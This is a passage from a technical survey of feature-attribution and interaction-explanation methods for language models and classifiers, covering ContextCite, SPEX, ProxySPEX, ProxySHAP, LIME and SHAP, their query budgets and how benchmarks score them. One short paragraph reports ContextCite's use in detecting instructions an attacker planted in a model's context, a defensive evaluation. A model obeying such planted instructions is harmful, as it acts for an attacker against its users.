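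Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the assumption that few sentences matter before relying on it. They removed sentences one at a time from the contexts of 1,000 news summarization examples and 1,000 question-answering examples. A sentence counted as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two. Statements generated by Llama-3-8B usually had only a few relevant sentences, even in long contexts. The count leaves out redundant sentences because each sentence was removed on its own.

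Because of this sparsity, the Lasso predicted the model's answers on new masks better than least squares did when queries were few. In one example, 32 queries gave an accurate surrogate for a context of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the response. Under Wainwright's formula, the Lasso threshold for 98 features is about 21 queries if two matter and 31 if three do, so 32 is plausible for very sparse cases but low otherwise.

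In a broader test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the statement fell. They also checked how well the scores ranked the effects of random masks. On three datasets and two small language models, ContextCite with 32 queries matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and removing each sentence on its own. It improved further with up to 256 queries, and it also beat the other methods in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B. No method can beat removing each sentence on its own at finding the one whose removal matters most, because that procedure measures the effect directly.

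The number of queries ContextCite saves depends on the length of the context. The news articles averaged 32 sentences, so removing each sentence in turn would have taken 33 queries, about as many as ContextCite used. ContextCite does save queries on the Wikipedia articles in one of the question-answering datasets, which averaged 166 sentences and had as many as 872.

ContextCite also found instructions that an attacker had planted in the context. It ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time, although the attack sets were small, with 20 handwritten cases in one and 22 automatically generated in another.

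Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear surrogate to fail when many sentences hold the same information. For example, if five sentences each state the answer, the response changes only when a mask removes all five, which one mask in 32 does on average. In 36% of runs with 32 queries, no mask would remove all five, and they would all seem irrelevant. Even with unlimited queries, the surrogate would give each sentence only a sixteenth of their joint effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend holding back a few masks to test the surrogate before trusting its scores.

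With words as features instead of sentences, ContextCite's scores predicted the effects of random masks less well on a reading task, though it still matched or beat the other methods. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because a statement depends on many individual words, or because words interact more strongly than sentences do.

### Measuring an interaction directly

Four queries are enough to isolate the interaction between two features. In the four-word review, the output with both words, minus the output with only "superb", minus the output with only "weak", plus the output with neither, is

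0.60 − 0.90 − 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.10

Everything that either word contributes alone cancels out, leaving the extra 0.10 that "superb" adds when "weak" is present.

Tyagi and Vybiral (2018), in *Learning general sparse additive models from point queries in high dimensions*, extend this to groups of features. They study functions that are sums of a few terms, each depending on only a few features, and let the explainer choose every query. To find interacting pairs, they divide the features into two groups and combine the answers to four queries so that only pairs with one member in each group remain. Each remaining pair enters the total with a random plus or minus sign. Repeating this with new random signs gives more totals, and enough of them form a sparse recovery problem in which the unknowns are pairs instead of single features.

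A single division of the features into groups misses any pair that falls in the same group, so the procedure has to use several divisions. If each feature has a different binary number, dividing the features by each digit in turn separates every pair at least once, because two different numbers differ in at least one digit. For 1,024 features, ten divisions are enough to cover all 523,776 pairs.

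Tyagi and Vybiral's bound on the number of queries grows as k log(d/k), as in group testing, if the model has only single-feature terms. For p interacting pairs, it grows as p log(d²/p) log d. The constants depend on how steep the terms are. Every term must also exceed a known minimum size somewhere, or the method can't tell it from zero. The method tolerates small errors in the answers, and repeating queries can average out larger random errors. For interactions of three or more features, the bound grows with the square of the number of interactions.

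*Learning to Understand* applies group testing directly to masks. It writes the model's output as a sum of terms, each counted only when the mask keeps every feature in a certain set. If K terms are nonzero and each involves at most t features, the number of queries grows as K t log d. The proof assumes that the sets with nonzero terms are chosen at random from all possible small sets, and its error vanishes only as the problem grows. For the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", a sentiment model has strongly negative terms for "never" and "fails" alone but a strongly positive term for the pair, an interaction that a list of single words can't express.

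These terms are sensitive to noise because each one is an alternating sum of outputs, in which small errors can accumulate. Several of the same researchers later reported that the algorithm fails in practice for this reason, and they replaced the terms with others that don't amplify errors.

### How SPEX writes a model's output

The replacement is SPEX, which Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, built to find interactions among as many as 1,000 or more features. It uses the Fourier expansion of the model's output over masks:

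f(z) = Σ F(A) × (−1)^(number of features in A that z keeps)

The sum runs over all 2ᵈ sets A of features. Each term adds its coefficient F(A) when the mask keeps an even number of the features in A and subtracts it when the number is odd.

Only four of the 16 Fourier coefficients for the four-word review are nonzero. The empty set's coefficient is 0.525, the average output. The coefficients for "superb" (−0.225) and "weak" (0.175) are −½ times their target weights under equally weighted masks. The pair's coefficient is 0.025, which equals the linear surrogate's misfit. For the classifier that responds to exactly one of "not" and "bad", a linear surrogate gives both words zero weight, but the Fourier expansion represents the whole rule with a constant of 0.5 and a pair coefficient of −0.5.

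SPEX requires the expansion to be sparse, with only a few large coefficients, and of low degree, with each of those coefficients involving few features.

### Collisions, codes and message passing

SPEX starts by adding the coefficients together in groups. It draws b random subsets of the features and combines them in every possible way to build 2ᵇ masks. A Fourier transform of the model's outputs on these masks gives 2ᵇ totals, and each coefficient F(A) contributes to exactly one of them. With b = 8, all 2ᵈ coefficients fall into 256 totals. If only a few coefficients are large, many totals contain just one large coefficient and some small ones.

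Such a total shows the size of a coefficient but not its set A. To identify A, SPEX repeats the 256 masks, flipping a chosen pattern of features in each one from kept to removed or the reverse. The coefficient keeps its size, and its sign changes only if the pattern contains an odd number of the features in A. Each pattern therefore gives one bit of information about A. Flipping one feature at a time would show directly which features are in A, but would take d patterns.

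SPEX takes its patterns from a BCH code, an error-correcting code developed for noisy transmission. The code identifies any set of up to t features from about t log₂ d bits. Kang and colleagues set t = 5. Clutter in a total can flip some signs, but basic decoding is certain to succeed if the number of features in A plus the number of wrong bits is at most five. For an interaction of three features, it can therefore tolerate two wrong bits. SPEX also uses the sizes of the totals to judge which signs are doubtful, which lets it correct some cases beyond this limit.

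Large coefficients sometimes share a total, so SPEX repeats the procedure C = 3 times with new random subsets. If there are 100 large coefficients, each has a 68% chance of being alone in its total in one repetition and a 97% chance in at least one of three. Once SPEX has decoded a coefficient, it subtracts it from the totals in all three repetitions. This can leave another coefficient alone, which SPEX then decodes and subtracts, a process coding theorists call message passing.

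The number of queries is approximately

C · 2ᵇ · t · log₂ d = 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ d

This gives about 25,500 queries for 100 features and 38,000 for 1,000. The experiments used somewhat more, 31,488 and 43,008, because BCH codes come only in certain lengths and each repetition also needs one unflipped set of masks. For 100 features, the code has 40 patterns, so the count is 3 × 256 × 41. For comparison, there are over 79 million sets of one to five features among 100. The queries are independent, so they can run in parallel.

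### What SPEX found

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, DROP (a reading task that requires counting and arithmetic) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts from several documents). The features were words for the reviews and DROP, and sentences for HotpotQA. The researchers measured fidelity as the share of variation in the model's output that the surrogate predicted on 10,000 new random masks. The table compares SPEX with a linear surrogate and, where feasible, with a regression on all single features and pairs.

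| Task | Features (d) | Terms SPEX found | SPEX | Linear | With all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 16–31 | 209 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 | – |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP | 32–63 | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 79 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
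| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

SPEX beat the linear surrogate in every row of the table, by margins from 0.04 to 0.49. The regression on all pairs did slightly better than SPEX on HotpotQA with 32 to 63 sentences, but including every pair soon makes it too slow. LIME's fidelity was nearly the same as the linear surrogate's.

SPEX found fewer terms in longer reviews, and its fidelity fell from 0.97 to 0.71. The Fourier terms are uncorrelated under random masks, so most of the unexplained 29% of the variation must lie in terms that SPEX didn't find. The lower count could mean that the model's output becomes simpler in longer reviews, or that the output includes many small terms that SPEX missed.

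Kang and colleagues also used each surrogate to predict which features' removal would change the output most, then removed those features. On film reviews, SPEX was about as good as regressions that included pairs of features. On DROP and HotpotQA inputs with 32 to 63 features, it beat every other method, and on longer inputs it beat the linear methods. This test measures the effect of removal on the model itself, so it is more informative about influence than fidelity is.

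In HotpotQA, people labeled the sentences needed to answer each question. The features in SPEX's ten strongest interactions were labeled sentences more often than for two methods that enumerate every set of up to three features. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labeled sentences. As with the human ratings of GLIME, this agreement doesn't prove that the model used those features.

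Kang and colleagues checked SPEX more directly with a modified trolley problem. In their version, the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, and pulling the lever would only strain the reader, who hasn't stretched. GPT-4o mini was wrong 92.1% of the time, rejecting the statement that one should not pull the lever. SPEX found a negative interaction between both mentions of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests the model may have been answering the original problem. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, was right 11.8% of the time. For this model, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, about stretching, although that sentence should make the right answer easier to find. Deleting that sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8%.

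### ProxySPEX and the use of hierarchy

Tens of thousands of queries take a lot of computation when each one runs a large language model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of queries by assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If three features interact strongly, some of the pairs and single features among them should also have large coefficients.

To check this, they ran SPEX on 20 film reviews and 20 pairs of images and captions until its fidelity exceeded 0.9. For each set of features with one of the largest coefficients, they left out each feature in turn and counted how often the smaller set also had one of the largest coefficients. On average, it did more than 80% of the time for both tasks. The models were DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and CLIP, which matches images with captions, so this is not direct evidence about large generative models.

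ProxySPEX queries the model on uniformly random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the model's answers. Gradient-boosted trees are sums of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it. ProxySPEX calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly from their branches, without more queries. It keeps the largest coefficients, and about 200 were enough to preserve nearly all the fidelity on film reviews and image captions. It can then refit them to the model's original answers.

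Decision trees suit hierarchical functions because they grow one split at a time. Once a tree has split on an influential word, it can split on a second word that matters only when the first is present. The rule "exactly one of these two words is present" is much harder to learn. With masks that keep half the words, splitting on either word alone doesn't reduce the error, so the tree-growing procedure has no basis for choosing either one. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that boosted trees did poorly in a simulation with ten random five-feature terms and none of their subsets, which SPEX doesn't need.

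The budget in the experiments was

n = α · d · log₂ d

with α between 2 and 8. For 100 features this means 1,300 to 5,300 queries. Butler and colleagues call the formula a heuristic that the bounds from sparse recovery, or compressed sensing, only guide. They assume that the number of large terms grows in proportion to d. No theorem guarantees that this budget is enough for boosted trees or for any particular model. It also grows much faster with d than the SPEX formula. At 1,000 features and α = 8, it comes to about 80,000 queries, almost twice what SPEX used.

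On inputs with 60 to 512 features, ProxySPEX's fidelity was about 15% to 25% higher than the Lasso's on average. The Lasso stopped improving as the number of queries grew, as a linear surrogate should once all its remaining error comes from misfit. SPEX was competitive with the Lasso only at the largest query budgets. On film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's fidelity with about a tenth of the queries, but it was only about three and five times faster, respectively, because training the trees also takes time.

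Butler and colleagues also removed the features that each surrogate ranked as most influential. Removing ProxySPEX's choices changed the output over 20% more than removing the Lasso's. At the same budget, SPEX did worse than the Lasso on every dataset except the film reviews.

In another experiment, the features were 96 attention heads, components that pass information between words inside a Llama model. ProxySPEX and the Lasso each learned from 5,000 random sets of disabled heads and then chose which heads to keep. On history questions that neither method had used, the model was more accurate with the heads ProxySPEX chose.

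### Correcting the trees

The coefficients that ProxySPEX reports belong to its trees, which may differ from the model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, address this with ProxySHAP. They split the model's output into two parts,

model = trees + remaining error

and calculate the interactions of the trees exactly. They then estimate the interactions in the remaining error from the same queries and add them. The targets are averages of the four-query interaction measure over many choices of the other features, and similar averages for larger sets.

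The correction can add more error than it removes. For interactions among r ≥ 2 features, the bound on the variance of the added estimate grows as d^(r−1)/n. With 1,000 features, keeping this bound small requires n to be far above 1,000 for pairs and far above a million for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features.

Tests of ProxySHAP used 54 datasets of tables, text, images and graphs. For inputs with up to 25 features, the researchers could query every mask and compute the true interactions. Comparing estimates with these is a stricter test than fidelity. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, often by a factor of ten or more. It also worked with more than 1,000 features. Many of the tabular models were boosted trees, which favors an explainer built from trees, but ProxySHAP's advantage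 also held for neural networks.

### How sparse are large models?

The evidence for sparsity is strongest for short inputs, where researchers can query the model on every mask. *Learning to Understand* did this for a tumor classifier and two small language models, each with about 20 input features. A few thousand of roughly a million possible terms reproduced the outputs almost perfectly, and most of the important terms involved few features.

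Later work found the same pattern in generative models. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports highly sparse interactions in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a dataset of emotional comments. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduced language models' outputs on all masked inputs. That can still be a large number of interactions, since 3% of all possible interactions is about 31 with ten features but over 31,000 with 20.

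Sparsity also depends on how the function is written. A rule that requires ten features to all be present is a single term in the expansion used by *Learning to Understand*, but it has 1,024 Fourier coefficients of equal size. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) uses two kinds of term, one that counts when all its features are present and one that counts when at least one is, and divides the function between them to make it as sparse as possible. The resulting formula closely matched language models across masked inputs. A short description therefore exists, but SPEX might not find it, because SPEX searches for Fourier coefficients.

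Nobody can check every mask for long inputs, so the evidence is indirect. SPEX's fidelity of 0.48 on long DROP passages could mean that the function is sparse but SPEX decoded it badly, or that the function isn't sparse. Apart from the GPT-4o mini example, the SPEX and ProxySPEX experiments used language models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

Even a sparse explanation may be hard to use. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) assessed SPEX on HotpotQA and reported that it was more faithful than methods that score features separately, but noted that researchers still struggle to interpret complex logical interactions between words.

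Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when the sparse structure is missing. With 1,000 large coefficients spread over 256 totals, each has only a 2% chance of being alone in a total in one repetition and a 6% chance of being alone at least once in three, so collisions leave the decoding few isolated coefficients to start from. Testing on held-out masks can detect the failure as low fidelity, but it can't identify which features the surrogate missed.

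Changing one feature at a time can help when features interact. If a prediction needs ten of 100 features at once, methods that randomly keep half the features preserve the prediction only once in 1,024 queries on average. Removing one feature at a time identifies all ten with 101 queries. If any one of the ten is enough, the explainer can start from an empty input and add one feature at a time, using the same number of queries.

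## What do tests with known answers show?

The most direct way to check an explainer is to run it on a model whose influential features the researcher already knows. Ribeiro and colleagues included such a test when they introduced LIME in 2016. LIME has done worse in later tests, but in some of them an explanation is counted as wrong because it measures something different from what the researchers had in mind.

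### LIME's first test

Ribeiro and colleagues used two collections of 2,000 product reviews, one of books and one of DVDs. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees so that no prediction used more than ten words. Each explanation method then listed ten words per review and was scored on recall, the share of the words the model used that appeared in the list. With 15,000 queries per explanation, LIME's average recall was above 90% for both kinds of model on both collections.

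The test compared LIME with three other methods. The first picked words at random. The second, a greedy method, repeatedly removed the word that contributed most to the predicted class until the prediction changed or it had removed ten words. The third, Parzen, fitted a smooth approximation to the whole classifier and picked the ten words with the steepest slopes. Parzen had low recall, and the greedy method did about as well on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees, because removing one word often leaves a tree's output unchanged.

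Recall doesn't penalize extra words, so if a prediction used four words, a list of those four and six irrelevant ones still scored 100%. The test therefore shows that LIME seldom missed a word the model used, but LIME may also have listed words the model didn't use. The test also used three times as many queries as the library's default.

Another of their tests works for any black-box model. They marked a random 25% of the words as untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. They then checked whether a simulated user would reach the same verdict from the explanation alone. LIME did best for all four types of classifier, including a random forest of 1,000 trees. The right answers came from querying the model, so the test measured the effect of removing words.

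### Models with known weights

Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, tested LIME on simple models trained on 20 tabular datasets. In logistic regression, the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are a sum of terms w_j x_j, each a coefficient times the feature's value. The researchers used these terms as the true scores and applied the explainers to the log odds, so the function being explained was exactly linear. The log odds of naive Bayes, another simple classifier, also split into one term per feature.

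The table shows the average rank correlation between the explainers' scores and the true ones, ignoring the scores' signs. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. LIME and SHAP used 5,000 samples each. Permutation importance replaces a feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in output.

| | Logistic regression, standardized columns | Logistic regression, columns scaled to 0–1 | Naive Bayes, standardized columns | Naive Bayes, columns scaled to 0–1 |
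|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Permutation importance | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

LIME's average for logistic regression with standardized columns combines results ranging from 0.05 on one dataset to 0.81 on another. Sampling error is an unlikely cause of this spread, since LIME's linear model can fit a linear function exactly and 5,000 queries are plenty for datasets with 3 to 58 columns.

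Part of the error arises because LIME's target weights ignore where a value falls within its range. In a standardized, bell-shaped column, every value between 0 and 0.67 gets a weight of about 0.43 times the coefficient. A column with coefficient 1 and value 0.05 has a true score of 0.05, and a column with coefficient 0.5 and value 0.6 has a true score of 0.30. LIME gives them about 0.43 and 0.22, which reverses their order, and more queries would not correct it.

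Rahnama and colleagues don't explain why rescaling the columns matters so much, and only for logistic regression. The definition of the true scores may explain this. The term w_j x_j measures a feature's contribution relative to a value of zero. Zero is the column's average after standardizing but its minimum after scaling to 0–1, so the true scores change even if the model's predictions don't. LIME compares a value with the column's other ranges under either scaling, so its weights barely change. For naive Bayes, the true scores don't depend on the scaling, and LIME's correlation changed little.

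The runs may also contain an error, so the published figures for LIME are only a rough guide. For logistic regression with standardized numerical columns, permutation importance should equal the true score apart from its sign, and so rank the features almost perfectly. But its correlation was only 0.59 on a diabetes dataset whose eight columns are all numerical.

*Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test in a later version with 40 datasets. It reported that LIME and SHAP passed for linear regression but often failed for logistic regression and naive Bayes. The explainers again received the log odds, so logistic regression gave them a linear function too. The data may explain the difference. The linear regression datasets had at most 15 columns, while the classification datasets had up to 58, many of them categorical.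 With the usual coding, a category that doesn't apply to a row has a value of zero, so its true score is also zero, even if the prediction would change if the category did apply.

*OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark for explanation methods, treats the weights of a logistic regression as the correct explanation. In its test on 1,000 synthetic inputs, the model's gradient scored a perfect 1.000 on every measure of agreement. This score was guaranteed because the gradient of a logistic regression is its weights multiplied by a common factor. Rahnama and colleagues object that the benchmark uses the same correct explanation for every input, while a local explanation should depend on the input.

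### Who sets the right answer?

The choice of what counts as the correct answer matters even more for models that compute more complicated functions. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) generated 2,000 formulas, each a sum of terms that use one or more features. They varied the number of features, terms and unused features, and the complexity of the interactions. They treated each term's value as its true contribution. If a term combined several features, they compared its value with the sum of the explainer's scores for those features.

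Errors grew for every explainer as the number of features and interactions rose. LIME produced no explanation for many of the harder formulas, and only for that reason seemed to improve with more features. On models trained on real data, the researchers measured error as cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of scores are proportional and 1 when they are unrelated. For additive models built from smooth curves, LIME's error was between 0.71 and 0.95, and SHAP's was at most 0.003. LIME's error was lower for additive neural networks on the same three tabular datasets, from 0.06 to 0.19.

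The scoring favored SHAP over LIME. For a sum of single-feature terms, an exact Shapley value is the term's value minus its average, and Carmichael and Scheirer added the true average back before comparing. For LIME, they multiplied each fitted slope by the feature's value, so a perfect local line would fail the test. For example, if a term is x² and x is 3, the true contribution is 9, but the exact slope is 6, and multiplying it by 3 gives 18.

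Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, calculated the true importance of each feature from the trained model itself. For tabular data, they trained a neural network on three columns with values from 0 to 1, and defined a column's true importance as the change in output when its value dropped by 0.01. They scored each method by how much its shares of importance overlapped with the true shares, with 1 as a perfect match. LIME scored 0.56, the lowest of six methods, and the gradient scored highest with 0.98.

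LIME used 1,500 samples for this test, but three columns have only eight possible masks, so sampling error can't explain its score. LIME and the answer key measured different changes. LIME was set to replace removed values with zero, while the answer key measured the effect of a tiny decrease, which is almost the definition of a gradient. If the output rises with a column up to 0.5 and is flat above that, then at 0.9 a tiny decrease has no effect on the output, but replacing the value with zero changes it a lot. The other three methods that compared the input with zero scored between 0.60 and 0.64.

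LIME's rank in the same study's image test depended on the score used. The network classified silhouettes of birds, and the true importance of a wing or beak was the effect of removing it. LIME again came last of six methods on overlap, with 0.29, but it came first on a score for telling important pixels from random ones, with 0.93, and on a third score. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME's patches separated the bird from the background but did not mark the right parts of the bird as important.

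Some benchmarks take the correct answer from the formula that generated the training data, but the trained model may not follow that formula. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives an example of a neural network whose behaviour doesn't match the importance scores built into its data, so an explainer that describes the network correctly scores poorly.

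In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) trained decision trees and random forests on 24 datasets with two features. In half of the datasets, the label depended only on the first feature. They found that LIME gave the second feature about as much importance as the first, and they advise against using LIME when a dataset has irrelevant variables. However, they had flipped half of the labels in a third of the datasets, which made those labels random. In one of these datasets, the answer key gives the first feature about 91% of the importance, but the trained tree relied entirely on the second.

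That can't be the whole explanation, because the trees trained on cleaner labels barely used the second feature. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that in tabular LIME, a feature the model doesn't use has a target weight of zero. With 5,000 queries, chance would raise that weight to about 0.02 at most, while the first feature's weight would be roughly 0.67. So LIME's settings in this study may have differed from the defaults.

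In the other 12 datasets, the label was 1 when exactly one of two conditions held, and the answer key split the importance evenly between them. Ayad and colleagues rescaled each explainer's scores to add up to one. For this kind of rule, the weights LIME tries to estimate can both be close to zero, and rescaling then turns chance errors into apparent importance. For example, weights of 0.01 and 0.03 become 25% and 75%.

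Two approaches avoid the mismatch between data and model. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, Guidotti's 2021 ground-truth evaluation tests explanations on classifiers built from known rules instead of trained ones. Rahnama and colleagues report that, for classifiers built from a formula, the evaluation finds the nearest point on the decision boundary and uses the formula's slopes there as the true scores. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs each dataset with a neural network whose weights the researchers set by hand so that it behaves exactly as intended. In both approaches, researchers still have to decide whether a feature's true score is a slope, a contribution or the effect of removing the feature.

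### Scoring without an answer key

For an ordinary trained model, nobody knows which features are truly influential, so researchers score explanations indirectly. The most common score is a removal, or deletion, curve, which records how quickly the output falls as the tester removes features in the order the explanation ranks them. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds the features back. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports average improvements of 36.3% in insertion and 39.6% in deletion for its method, LIMA. LIMA searches for its ranking by querying the model on growing sets of image regions. Because the model's confidence is part of what the search maximizes, LIMA is partly designed to score well on insertion.

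Removal scores can also reward a method for using the same replacement value as the test. Suppose a model adds the brightness of two image patches, A at 0.9 and B at 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Replacement used by the test | Change when A is replaced | Change when B is replaced | Winning one-patch list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.9 | 0.5 | A |
| White (1) | 0.1 | 0.5 | B |
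| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.4 | 0 | A |

An explainer that blacks out patches ranks A first, and one that whites them out ranks B first. Neither has made an error, but each scores higher than the other when the test replaces patches with the same colour it uses. In Luo and colleagues' comparison on photographs, the winner also changed with the replacement colour.

Even with a natural replacement value, which method does better can depend on the data. *On the Bias-Variance Characteristics of LIME and SHAP* (2022) compared the two methods on film recommendations by removing the most important features from a user's history. SHAP did better overall and for users with little recorded activity, but LIME did better for users with a lot. The paper attributes this to SHAP's requirement that the scores add up to the prediction, which makes its estimates less variable but more biased.

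Removing features can also create inputs unlike the model's training data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues built their test on images that partly avoid this problem, because the training set includes birds with missing parts. Another remedy is to remove the features an explanation ranks highest, retrain the model, and measure how much accuracy it loses. This takes a lot of computing, and Rahnama and colleagues add that nobody has shown that the retrained model works like the original, which is the model being explained.

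The third common score is fidelity, measured on masks that the explainer didn't use for fitting, as in the evaluation of SPEX. Fidelity and retraining can both fail to detect a wrong explanation. In a small example, columns A and B are each half zeros and half ones, and they agree in 99.5% of real rows. The label equals A, and the model uses only A. One explanation correctly lists A, and another incorrectly lists B.

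| Test | Explanation lists A (right) | Explanation lists B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on realistic rows | 100% of variation | 98% of variation |
| Fidelity when A and B vary independently | 100% of variation | 0% |
| Replacing the listed column's 1 with 0 | output falls by 1 | no change |
| Accuracy lost by retraining without the listed column | 0.5 percentage points | none |

On realistic rows, the wrong explanation, which credits B instead of A, has almost perfect fidelity because B nearly always matches A. Retraining without A makes A look almost useless, because the new model uses B instead. Independent masks and direct removal both reveal the error, but they query the model on rows that rarely occur.

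*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes AXE, a framework for judging explanations by how well their features predict the model's outputs. It argues that evaluation should disregard the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs such as these rows. By that standard, listing B is almost as good as listing A, which would not satisfy an auditor.

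*OpenXAI* shows that a removal-type score can reveal little even when the answer is known. It changes the features an explanation ranks highest and measures the effect on the prediction, then does the same with the remaining features. For the logistic regression, the perfect ranking scored 0.096 on its top features and 0.090 on the rest, while a random ranking scored 0.047 and 0.122. The perfect ranking's two scores were close because the model's sensitivity was spread over many features. Someone who saw only those two scores might conclude that the explanation had found barely half of what mattered.

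### When methods disagree

Two explainers often list different important features for the same prediction. On a credit dataset with 23 columns, Ayad and colleagues found that LIME shared only six of its ten most important features with the SHAP methods. Two random lists of ten would share 4.3 features on average, and six or more about 16% of the time.

On an income dataset with 11 columns, several methods shared 90% of their top ten features. This was the lowest overlap possible, because any two lists of ten from 11 columns share at least nine. Reports of overlap should include the overlap expected by chance, especially when the lists contain most of the features.

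Disagreement between two methods proves that at least one is wrong only if both are meant to measure the same thing. For two interchangeable words, LIME's scores differ from occlusion's, yet both methods are correct. But two runs of LIME with identical settings can differ only because of sampling error.

Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are correct either. In the tests with two features, the SHAP methods agreed closely with one another, but Ayad and colleagues found them the furthest from the known answers. Methods that share a definition and a replacement value will also share the errors that come from them.

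### What an outside auditor can check

In the tests so far, the tester could query the model at will. People affected by a company's decisions usually see only those decisions and the company's explanations, and the company may have an interest in making the explanations look good. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines how much these people can verify by pooling what they know.

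In their setting, the auditor sees m inputs drawn at random from the population, along with the model's yes-or-no decision and an explanation for each. The auditor can't submit other inputs. Each explanation gives a region around the input and a simple rule meant to reproduce the model's decisions there. An explanation is bad if its rule disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share of the population inside its region, and the auditor must estimate what share of all explanations are bad.

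To check a rule, the auditor needs other people's cases that fall in the same region. How often cases do so depends on the locality, λ, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define as the share of the population inside the smallest region. They prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/λ. With many fewer, every auditing method has some model and explainer for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. They also give a method that succeeds with a number of cases proportional to 1/λ, apart from logarithms and terms for the desired accuracy.

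The lower bound takes some work to prove because an auditor could try to combine weak evidence from many regions. If λ is one in a billion, two cases from the same region may turn up after tens of thousands of cases. The proof therefore uses models for which a few cases from a region give no information about whether that region's rule is good. The auditor needs many cases from the same region, and those are far rarer than pairs.

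The amount of data needed grows rapidly with the dimension d because the regions where an explanation is accurate can be very small in high dimensions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg place the population on three concentric spheres of nearly equal size, with a model that outputs "no" on the middle sphere and "yes" on the other two. For any ball around a point on the outer sphere, either every linear rule is wrong on at least a sixth of the population in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the whole population.

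| Features (d) | Largest share of the population in an accurate region |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 81 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 100 | 1 in 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ |

With 20 features, an auditor would on average need to see over a billion cases before another one fell into a given region. The spheres are an artificial worst case, and real data may vary in far fewer directions than it has features. But Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that explanations of images are at least as local in practice, because a linear rule fitted around one photograph is unlikely to be useful for another.

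The result applies only loosely to LIME, because LIME's kernel fades gradually and doesn't mark out a region. It doesn't cover Shapley values, which have no region either. It also assumes that the auditor can't query the model. An auditor who can query it can create altered inputs near the one in question instead of waiting for similar cases to occur. For any d, about 740 queries are enough to estimate how often one explanation's rule disagrees with the model, to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. This estimate covers only the altered inputs, which may not resemble real cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise conclude that auditors need more access to the model, and they stress that an explanation can pass such a check and still mislead.

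### Has anyone tested the scaling?

Sparse recovery theory predicts how the number of queries should grow with d and k. Checking this prediction requires a test that varies d, k and n separately and records how often the list is exactly right. The table shows how closely the tests match this design.

| Test | Features (d) | Features that matter (k) | Queries (n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, reviews | varies with the review | at most 10 | 15,000 |
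| Rahnama and colleagues, 20 datasets | 3 to 58 | not controlled | 5,000 |
| Carmichael and Scheirer, 2,000 formulas | varied | varied | not varied |
| Ayad and colleagues, synthetic data | 2 | 1 or 2 | not varied |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, tables | 3 | 3 | 1,500 |
| Karakaya and Ercetin, simulation | 12 | 2 | varied |

None of them varies all three. Koriche and colleagues varied n on four of their 16 datasets, but they had no answer key for k. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) presents the XAI-Bench library, which generates synthetic data with adjustable settings and could supply part of such a test. According to Rahnama and colleagues, the paper found that LIME, SHAP and MAPLE all failed when a dataset had many uninformative features. Sithakoul (2024) cautions in *BEExAI* that synthetic data may not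 represent real situations, but a test of scaling needs control more than realism.

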